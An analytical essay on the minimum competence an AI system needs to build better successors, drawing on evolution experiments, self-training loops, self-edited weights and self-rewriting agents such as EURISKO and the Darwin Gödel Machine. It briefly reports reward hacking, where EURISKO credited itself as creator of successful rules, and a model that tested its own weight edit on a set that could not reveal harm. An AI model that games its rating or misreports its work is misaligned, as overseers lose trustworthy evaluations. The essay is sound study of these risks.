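Some of the evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants also became clever on separate lines. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the line leading to observers, so these other cases suggest that blind search produces such abilities fairly reliably once nervous systems exist. However, nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and could have been a fluke. No one knows whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into something like ours.

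The timing of our arrival is compatible with evolution having needed a few very unlikely steps to produce intelligence, but not with hundreds. If the path to intelligence includes n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all of them within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable period, assuming the planet will stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it appears this early would be roughly 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 per cent for seven hard steps and about 1 per cent for twenty.

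In a chain of AI successors, a hard step would be a change that the system almost never proposes and can't reach through a series of smaller gains. One such step could stop a weak system, because a laboratory can't count on the kind of luck that evolution may have needed to get through its hard steps on Earth.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

Nobody can rerun the evolution of intelligence, but Richard Lenski, one of the biologists behind the Avida experiment, began a smaller evolution experiment in the laboratory in 1988, and it is still running. *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025) reports that he wanted to know whether evolution repeats itself, so he started twelve flasks of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, someone moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply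 a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the samples from generation 82,500 were frozen in November 2025.

Frozen bacteria can be revived, so researchers can let an ancestor compete with its own descendants in the same flask. Fitness, w, is the ratio of their growth rates during such a competition. Two simple curves describe how it changed over the first 50,000 generations, t:

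- with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 · t / (t + 4,431)
- without a ceiling: w = (1 + 0.00515 · t)^0.095

The first curve can never pass about 1.70, while the second keeps rising, though more and more slowly.

| Generation | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The second curve fitted the existing data better. To test whether it also predicted new data, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the curve without a ceiling had predicted 3.9 per cent and the one with a ceiling 1.3 per cent. Fink and Manhart later reanalysed the older competitions with a different measure of fitness (*Quantifying microbial fitness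 in high-throughput experiments*, 2026), which changed the ranking of the populations but not the long-term trend.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains how such a curve can arise. Helpful mutations bring smaller advantages to bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete with one another. These effects slow the gains without stopping them.

This is the best evidence so far that blind improvement can continue for tens of thousands of generations, even when the environment doesn't change. But improvement without a ceiling can be so slow that a company needing a better model next year would find it hard to tell from a plateau. If the second curve continued to hold, the bacteria would be twice as fit as their ancestor after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. Reaching three times the ancestor's fitness would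 take more than 8,000 years.

#### Fitter, but not more able

Rising fitness also doesn't mean that the bacteria can do more things, because fitness here measures how well they compete for glucose in one kind of flask. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, grew the bacteria on a range of other foods and compared their growth rates with the ancestor's. At generation 20,000, there were 165 increases and 99 decreases. By generation 50,000, there were 119 increases and 167 decreases, although fitness on glucose had kept rising.

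The later losses came mostly from populations whose mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold. Lenski and colleagues studied nine populations and found that the three with these higher rates were the fittest. More mutations had brought faster progress on the one thing under selection, while damage built up in other abilities. An AI system that makes thousands of changes to its successor and judges them by a narrow benchmark could run into the same problem.

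One population did gain a striking new ability, eating citrate, after about 31,500 generations. The flasks had always contained plenty of citrate, but the ancestor couldn't use it as food under these conditions. To find out why the change took so long, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first mutation needed for eating citrate into bacteria from many points in the population's history. The mutation probably gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent, but other mutations brought larger gains then, so bacteria that had it would have lost out to their competitors. In 11 of 23 later strains, it was harmful. It could spread only after further mutations had made it useful again and the competition had slowed down.

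So the first step was available from the beginning, but selection favoured quicker gains. A person who knew that citrate was a large untapped food supply might have protected the early citrate-eaters until they improved. Research judgement includes this kind of patience, and its absence here delayed the adaptation by about fifteen years.

### Eigen's error threshold

Improvements can accumulate only if later generations keep them. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much inherited information natural selection can preserve when copying is imperfect. Suppose a sequence has L symbols, each copied wrongly with probability u, and the best sequence makes σ copies of itself in the time any other sequence makes one.

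1. A copy of the best sequence is free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.
2. The best sequence therefore makes about σ · e^(−uL) perfect copies for every copy that a rival makes.
3. If this number is below 1, the rivals outgrow it. To survive, the best sequence needs σ · e^(−uL) > 1, and taking logarithms gives

L < ln σ / u.

If the best sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its rivals (σ = 10) and each symbol has a 1 per cent chance of being miscopied, the limit on length is 2.303 / 0.01, or about 230 symbols. At 100 symbols, 37 per cent of copies are perfect, so the best sequence still outgrows its rivals by 3.7 to 1. At 300 symbols, only 5 per cent are perfect, so the ratio falls to 0.5 to 1 and the best sequence disappears.

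Halving the error rate doubles the limit to 460 symbols. The advantage σ would have to rise from 10 to 100 to have the same effect. The limit therefore depends far more on copying accuracy than on the size of the advantage over competitors.

The derivation assumes one best sequence, treats all others as equally bad, and ignores mutations that restore the best one. Real mutations are often harmless. The limit in the example roughly doubles if half of all mutations are harmless, according to the more general formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* stresses that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on how fitness varies among sequences. Where there is a threshold, though, a larger population hardly helps, because beyond the threshold the best sequence is lost even in an infinite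 population.

The threshold poses a puzzle about the origin of life. Early molecules had no machinery for correcting errors, and *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls even an error rate of 1 per cent optimistic for them. With a smaller advantage than in the example, that rate allows only about 100 symbols. *Hypercycle* describes what is known as Eigen's paradox, in which more accurate copying requires better machinery, but the instructions for that machinery are too long to survive inaccurate copying. This may be biology's closest parallel to von Neumann's critical size, although the minimum competence is in preserving information rather than designing anything.

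Computers copy files almost perfectly, so Eigen's formula doesn't limit the size of an AI model. But building a successor also involves changing the system. New training can damage an old ability, and rewritten code can break something that no test covers. Models can also lose information when they train on the output of earlier models. A developer who notices the loss can go back to a backup, which a population of molecules can't do.

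### Skills that pass from person to person

People copy one another's skills much less accurately than cells copy DNA, yet human technology has become far more complex over time. Nobody could invent a modern ship from nothing, but a shipbuilder of ordinary ability who inherits a working design may find a better way to attach the rudder. If the next generation keeps that improvement, it can build on it. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. It is probably a better precedent than bacteria for AI systems less capable than human researchers, because people partly understand the changes they make.

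The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built an influential model of how such knowledge can also be lost. As *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* explains, copying is inaccurate and learners try to imitate the most skilled people. A typical imitation falls short of the original by some amount α, but results vary by luck, with a spread β, and a few learners surpass their teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If results follow a Gumbel distribution, which later versions of the model use, the best skill among N learners changes in each generation by an average of

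−α + β · (0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows if this is positive and declines if it is negative. A population needs about 83 learners to avoid losing ground if α is five times β, and about 616 if it is seven times β. A larger population can make up for bad copying, but the size required grows exponentially with the difficulty of the skill. Population size hardly helps in Eigen's model, where the best sequence doesn't affect what the others copy. Henrich's model assumes a very good evaluator, since every learner can recognise the best person and imitate them.

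Both that assumption and the distribution are open to dispute. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of N learners improves more slowly as N grows, and if people copy at random or follow social cues, population size matters less. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) also found that population size has a much smaller effect under a different definition of complexity, and that the available evidence can't show which definition is right.

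Henrich's main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago. He argued that its population became too small to maintain complex tools. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* adds that critics have pointed to other small populations with highly complex technologies, though Henrich has replied to them. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for a critical population size.

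Contact between groups may matter as much as the size of any one group. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation in which small groups could keep useful knowledge through hard times as long as they picked it up from distant groups at least as fast as they lost it.

Experiments don't clearly favour large groups either. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also reports a test in which people made paper planes after seeing those made by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw a single earlier plane, and even then only about as much as it did for people who practised alone. People who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but may have had too much to remember to copy selectively. The experiment shows that people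 gain little from a good design if they can't identify and copy it, but it reveals little about technologies that nobody could invent alone, because paper planes are easy enough for one person to work out.

### Trading skill for trials

Evolution and culture both support the claim that retention and selection can substitute for skill. The cost of each improvement depends on how often proposals succeed and how much each test costs. If one in 10,000 of a weak system's proposals succeeds and a test costs a dollar, each improvement costs about $10,000, which a company would readily pay. If a test means training a large model for a million dollars, each improvement costs about $10 billion. At the same price per test, a system whose proposals succeed one time in 100 would need only about $100 million per improvement.

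Weak systems also need more accurate evaluators. Suppose a test suite accepts every real improvement but also wrongly accepts one in 1,000 useless or harmful changes. Out of 10,000 proposals from the weak system, it would accept one real improvement and about ten bad changes. Out of 10,000 from the better system, it would accept 100 real improvements, again with about ten bad changes. Natural selection can work despite many such mistakes because it tests every inherited change again in each generation. A chain of AI successors would also have to keep retesting old changes, or the bad ones could outweigh its few real gains.

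## Training loops in which models learn from their own output

A language model can produce its own training data. It answers a set of questions, a filter keeps some of the answers, and training on those makes the model more likely to give similar ones. The trained model then answers the next set. Researchers have run many such loops with models far below expert human level, so the results are more direct evidence of how competent a system must be to build a better successor than results from bacteria or simulated organisms. In most of these loops, though, people wrote the training code and it never changes, so the model gets better at its task but not necessarily at building models.

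### Losing the rare cases

In the best-known warning about such loops, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output lose the rare cases in the original data and degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse. Chen and colleagues recount the finding in their survey of 1,250 papers on self-improvement.

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses an unusual construction, and each generation of a model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences contains the construction is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. A model trained without the construction won't write it, so later generations can't recover it. Other samples may contain it two or three times, so its expected frequency doesn't fall, but its actual frequency drifts and can reach zero in any generation. Even if every model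 reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly, the construction disappears within five generations in about 73 per cent of cases, and within ten in about 84 per cent. Eigen's error threshold comes from inaccurate copying, whereas here small samples are enough to cause the loss. A model that favours its most likely sentences would lose the construction even sooner.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. If the first 1,000 sentences contain the construction and stay in every training set, the construction can't disappear from the data. Chen and colleagues describe a theory in which mixing in real data is one of several ways to restore the variety that a closed loop loses. They also cite Zenil's argument that degeneration follows if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. The share could shrink this way if a developer kept adding synthetic text to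 a fixed stock of human text.

A result from Dohmatob and colleagues, also from 2024, is less reassuring. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Keeping the original data may therefore prevent the worst losses without ensuring progress. Chen and colleagues conclude that completely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't need to be completely closed. They also conclude that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

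### Models that write and grade their own exercises

If a filter selects which answers to train on, training can make a model better than the one that wrote them. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024, in which one model writes several answers to a question and then scores them. Training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The model's judgements can also improve from round to round, which makes the loop recursive in a fairly strong sense. But a model that is confidently wrong is likely to approve its own mistake. Chen and colleagues cite later work by Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforce the errors it is most sure about.

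Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write the questions too. Their loop starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver. Each round works like this:

1. Training rewards the Challenger for maths questions that divide the Solver's answers. If a share p of the answers agree with the most common one, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. It is highest when half of them agree.
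2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
3. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that the loop treats as correct.
4. The loop keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
5. Training rewards the Solver for giving the label.

Huang and colleagues ran the loop with models of three sizes and tested them on standard maths benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent.

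| Weights in the model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model gained 5.5 points in that round, less than one point in each of the next two, and then lost about 2.5 points.

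Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent to 69 and then to 63. The questions had become harder, as intended. The Solver from the first round got 59 per cent of the first set right but only 47 per cent of the third. The loop looks for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and those are also the questions on which a vote among its answers is least reliable. The labels were getting worse while the benchmark scores were still rising, so anyone who watched only the scores would have noticed the problem late.

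Bad labels may not fully explain the decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost exactly where it had started. A variant designed to keep the questions more varied was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 52.6. Models that write their own questions therefore don't inevitably decline.

The smallest R-Zero model peaked first and the largest last, which suggests that such a loop keeps working longer for more competent models. But even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, finished well above its starting score, so any minimum competence needed to gain from R-Zero is below that model's.

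### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a more exact account of what a model can gain from its own answers. They measure how often the model is right, then use a judge to filter its answers and measure how often the remaining ones are right. The difference is the generation-verification gap. If training makes the model as accurate as the filtered answers, that round of training raises its accuracy by the size of the gap.

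Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and the judge makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| At chance | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The gap is 33 points with the better judge. If the judge does no better than chance, the model learns from half as many answers of the same quality, so it gains nothing.

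Filtering a model's answers raises the share that are right if the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. People often summarise this by saying that a model has to judge answers better than it produces them, which is a useful rule, but the judge's accuracy can be lower than the model's. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and the judge assesses both right and wrong answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The judge keeps 72 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers to 97 per cent. A judge that approved everything would be correct more often, at 90 per cent, but would leave the share unchanged. Song and colleagues found that models tend towards this kind of approval. When asked to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

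#### Why the gains stop

If the judge's mistakes were random, the model in the example could keep improving. Each round would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, so the share of right answers would rise from 40 per cent to 73, then 91, then 98. But Song and colleagues found that in models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer to get there.

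A judge that always makes the same mistakes would produce this pattern. Suppose the 12 wrong answers it kept contain an error it never detects, and the 8 right answers it rejected use a method it never accepts. After one round of training, the model produces only the kinds of answer that pass. The judge then approves everything, and progress stops at 73 per cent. When the same model produces and judges the answers, such repeated mistakes are likely, because whatever caused an error may also cause the model to approve it.

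Filtering out correct answers also does harm. Song and colleagues gave each model many attempts at a question and checked whether any succeeded. After self-training, the models were more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within many. They had become more reliable on questions they could often solve, but could no longer solve some that they had rarely solved before. This resembles model collapse, except that here the filter removes the rare cases.

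#### A minimum competence for judging

Song and colleagues found almost no gap in their smallest models, whichever way they asked the models to judge. These models could solve some problems but couldn't tell which of their solutions were right. Song and colleagues concluded that self-improvement requires a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason. Above that level, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, generally grew with the computing power used to train the model.

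The minimum size for improvement also depended on the task. Only the largest models improved at small four-by-four sudoku puzzles, even though people find a finished sudoku easy to check. One with 72 billion weights solved 9 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. Filtering added roughly nothing for related models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. No model gained much on trivia questions, since a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either.

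These models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the R-Zero results from the following year suggest that the minimum wasn't fixed. A model about the size of the smallest ones in the earlier study gained more than ten points. It belonged to a newer family, and the loop counted votes instead of asking the model to assess each answer, so being weak at judging answers mattered less. Some of R-Zero's first-round gain may also have come from better formatting. Song and colleagues saw accuracy rise by more than the gap after one round because the models had learned to put their answers in the required form.

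### Can the judge improve along with the model?

Several loops from 2026 also levelled off early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information. After the second round, a model with 3 billion weights still improved slightly, but one with 7 billion got slightly worse, and further rounds added little or nothing. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, the larger model's accuracy was 57.4, 58.0 and 58.4 per cent after successive rounds, while its performance on other kinds of query fell. These were single runs, so the small changes could be noise. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes how, in general, further training mostly teaches a model to imitate itself once the loop has used up the information the model can learn from it.

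Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to postpone this by training the judge as well. If the judge learned from its own scores, it would only become more confident in them. Chu and colleagues instead gave it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the model produced it:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, since training rewards the Solver for good answers and the Challenger only for difficult tasks.
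- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

The answers built from subtasks matter most for long-run progress. They give the judge examples slightly better than the Solver can usually produce, so the judge can recognise improvements the Solver hasn't yet made. With this method, models kept improving for at least ten rounds, while models in two comparison loops, including R-Zero, got worse after two rounds.

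This is good evidence that flaws in the loop's design partly cause early plateaus. It doesn't show that a model can improve without outside help, because the judge started as a model that its developers had already trained to evaluate answers. Ten rounds are also too few to rule out a ceiling.

### When the rules keep score

A loop can start with no skill if its evaluator is good enough. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and at first played random moves against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning. This search chose better moves than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the result of the game, and the improved network made the next search better. Within a day, AlphaZero played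 all three games at a superhuman level.

The rules determine who has won, however badly the players play, so AlphaZero didn't need to judge its own games well. Its opponent improved at the same rate, which kept the task difficult. Few kinds of research offer either advantage. Experts had also designed AlphaZero's network, search and training procedure, and these stayed the same while its play improved. AlphaZero is therefore strong evidence that a training loop can start with an unskilled system, but it provides little evidence that such a system could build a better learner.

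#### Longer and longer multiplications

Arithmetic is an intermediate case. Kellogg's *Recursive Improvement* describes an experiment from early 2025 with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A model that could multiply short numbers produced several answers to problems with slightly longer ones, then trained on the answers that won a vote. Repeating this let it multiply longer and longer numbers. Without the vote, performance held up for a couple of rounds but had collapsed by the tenth, because later models learned from the errors of earlier ones.

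Voting can make up for an unreliable judge, but only if the judge is right more often than wrong. With two possible answers and five independent voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, voting makes no difference. At 40 per cent, it makes things worse, because the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. These figures assume independent votes, and votes from copies of one model are never fully independent.

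The small steps keep the model in the range where voting helps. A model that multiplies five-digit numbers almost perfectly will usually do fairly well with six digits but might fail completely with ten. Kellogg points out that the method works only for problems that have clear answers and can be made harder in small increments. It suits benchmarks better than creative writing. Choosing what to research next also fits these requirements poorly.

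#### How far a reliable evaluator goes

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run a program, then models trained or prompted to judge, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Across the papers they surveyed, loops with more reliable evaluators tended to improve more. They call this a qualitative pattern and didn't measure it.

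A loop with a less reliable evaluator can still produce better results. Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks and runs the programs to check its answers, has a more reliable evaluator than R-Zero. Yet in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero produced higher maths scores with all four base models they tried. Absolute Zero's evaluator was reliable for checking code, but the benchmarks tested maths.

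A correct reward doesn't guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues describe work by Lin in which a model learned to write code and earned a reward only for programs that worked. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. So a chain of successors can fail because of its training method even when its evaluator makes no mistakes.

### A model that edits its own weights

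In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model more of the work of building its successor. In earlier work, such as *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training data and chooses some of the settings, but ordinary training then changes the weights. Fan and colleagues blocked ordinary training, so their model, an open one with 27 billion weights, had to change its weights by writing code.

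In each session, the model is given its graded answers to practice maths problems. It can inspect its weights and internal activity, run up to 200 pieces of code, and run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare an edited version with the original on the same problems. At the end, it submits an edit or withdraws it.

Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights rather than from the previous session's result. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. Fan and colleagues tested the three edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each problem.

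| Version | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% |

The edit from session 1 reached 57.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The accuracy curve rises because each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the three happened to come in order from worst to best. Three unrelated edits would come in that order one time in six.

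The individual gains from sessions 2 and 8 are convincing, however. The original model often reached the right result and then repeated itself until it ran out of space. The best edit slightly increased one setting in 48 of the model's layers, and more answers finished before space ran out. Most of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, so further edits of the same kind would stop helping once nearly all answers finished.

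#### Did the smaller models fall below a threshold?

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-weight model never edited itself, and most of the code it wrote failed to run. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and eventually withdrew its edits after every edited version failed. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not show a drop in accuracy.

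The success counts are only weak evidence of a threshold. Each smaller model had a single analysed session on its own weights. The largest model had 12, including two under an earlier version of the procedure, and only three produced a significant improvement. If the smaller models also succeeded one time in four, there would be about a 42 per cent chance of all three failing. The largest model also failed to find an edit worth keeping when it used the same answer length as the smaller models. It succeeded after Fan and colleagues shortened the practice answers, which left time for more tests.

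A repair task provides better evidence because it guarantees there is something to fix. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of each model with noise, so that the copy solved nothing, and asked the undamaged model to repair it. The largest model found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged version. Its repair also included 19 unnecessary changes, without which accuracy would have been 55 per cent. The three smaller models left their copies at zero.

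Fan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to experimentation. The smaller models guessed, and often ignored what their tests showed. The largest compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, made edits based on the difference, and dropped those that failed. In its eight later sessions, it also had to see its results on reserved problems before submitting anything. The smaller models never had this safeguard. With it, the 9-billion-weight model could have seen that its edit was ruinous, but it would still have had to find a better one.

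This loop may well require a minimum competence, reached somewhere between 9 and 27 billion weights in this model family. A model with 27 billion weights is still far from an expert machine-learning researcher, so the minimum would be well below expert level. But this is only the minimum for building one better version. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to let an edited model run the next session, so nobody yet knows whether the improved model is also better at improving models.

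### Supervising a stronger successor

If a chain of successors works, each system is weaker than the one it helps to train, so it may have to grade answers that it couldn't have written. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When the training method let GPT-4 keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was far better than its supervisor, but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels.

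The stronger model, or student, can surpass its weak supervisor because it already has much of the ability from its earlier training. The supervisor's labels mainly indicate the intended task, so they can draw out an ability the student already has but can't supply one it lacks. If, say, 30 per cent of the labels are wrong but the errors are scattered at random, no simple rule reproduces the errors, and the rule that fits the labels best may be the correct one. But the student may learn errors that are consistent. If the supervisor always rates longer answers higher, for example, the student can learn to write longer answers.

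Song and colleagues found a related limit when they used one model to filter another's answers. A given judge helped less as the model it judged became stronger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. Small models sometimes gave no benefit when they judged larger ones. A developer who kept one judge for a whole chain of successors would therefore expect it to become less and less useful. Letting each successor judge the next would keep the difference in ability small, but a consistent error could then pass down the chain.

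Better methods can recover much more from a weak supervisor, as Claude-based agents showed with small models in Anthropic's safety project. But the researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how well each method worked. Developers who train a successor beyond what any existing evaluator can judge won't have correct answers to check against.

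## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that edits its own harness can change part of the procedure that improves it, which most training loops can't do. Rewriting a few files also costs much less than training a model. Programmers tried to build programs that rewrite themselves in this way long before language models existed.

### EURISKO

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule might be to look for a narrower version of any concept that is only occasionally useful. EURISKO stored its rules in the same format as everything else it worked on, so it could apply them to one another and produce new ones.

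EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the game's rules. Lenat reviewed the results between runs and steered the program, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. One of EURISKO's own rules raised its rating by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful rules, an early case of reward hacking.

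Then EURISKO stopped producing useful new rules. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that programs like this depend heavily on having a notation in which a small change to a meaningful rule usually gives another meaningful rule rather than nonsense. Lenat also came to think that EURISKO had too little knowledge of the world, and he spent most of his later career on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that each improvement led to too few further improvements, which in Burtsev's terms means a reproduction number below 1. That describes the stall but doesn't explain it. Lenat didn't publish the source code, so for decades nobody could rerun the program with a better notation or more knowledge to see which made the difference.

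### One loop, several models

Language models have much of what Lenat thought EURISKO lacked. They contain a lot of knowledge about the world, and the programs they edit usually still make sense. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

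Average performance on held-out puzzles rose from round to round when the language model was GPT-4, but fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Only the model changed, so this comes close to testing whether the loop requires a minimum level of competence. However, the comparison covered one kind of puzzle and a few rounds, and a weak model might have done better with many more attempts. GPT-4 was also far from an expert machine-learning researcher in 2023, so if this loop has a minimum, it is well below expert level.

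*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes a similar pattern in work by Xue and Yang, in which a model designs its own improvement process as it goes. The model's process beat ones designed by people when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was of medium strength. The medium-strength model may still have improved something, since outperforming a process designed by people is harder than making any improvement at all.

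### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine may change its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and those that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
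2. A fixed procedure analyses the parent's test logs and code, and turns them into an instruction, such as adding a more precise editing tool.
3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to a larger set.
5. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

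To see how the first step spreads the search, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks and has three children gets a weight of 10. A childless agent that solves 30 per cent gets a weight of 30, so the system is three times as likely to pick it.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks solved. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the results of versions with one part removed. Polyglot is a second coding benchmark, used here with 50 tasks.

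| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system always modifies its latest working version, so one bad change makes every later change harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. These drops resemble the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida.

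The third row of results, in which the original agent made all the changes, matters most for recursion. The best agent in that row still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain didn't require a better agent to make the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that these gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that better agents also made better changes. On Polyglot, however, the difference between 38 and 28 per cent is only five tasks, which could easily be chance. The best agent's score also fell to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, partly because the search had picked it for doing well on the smaller set.

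Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all these changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say it could not match the experts who build such agents by hand, and they think this is why the search needed so much computing, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks. Only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. The rest could not produce successors, but the search continued because the archive kept their parents.

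#### The best performer may be a poor ancestor

Choosing parents by score assumes that an agent that solves more tasks will also have better descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and how well its descendants do, and built the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address it. Their measure pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants and equals S / (S + F), where S is the number of successes and F is the number of failures.

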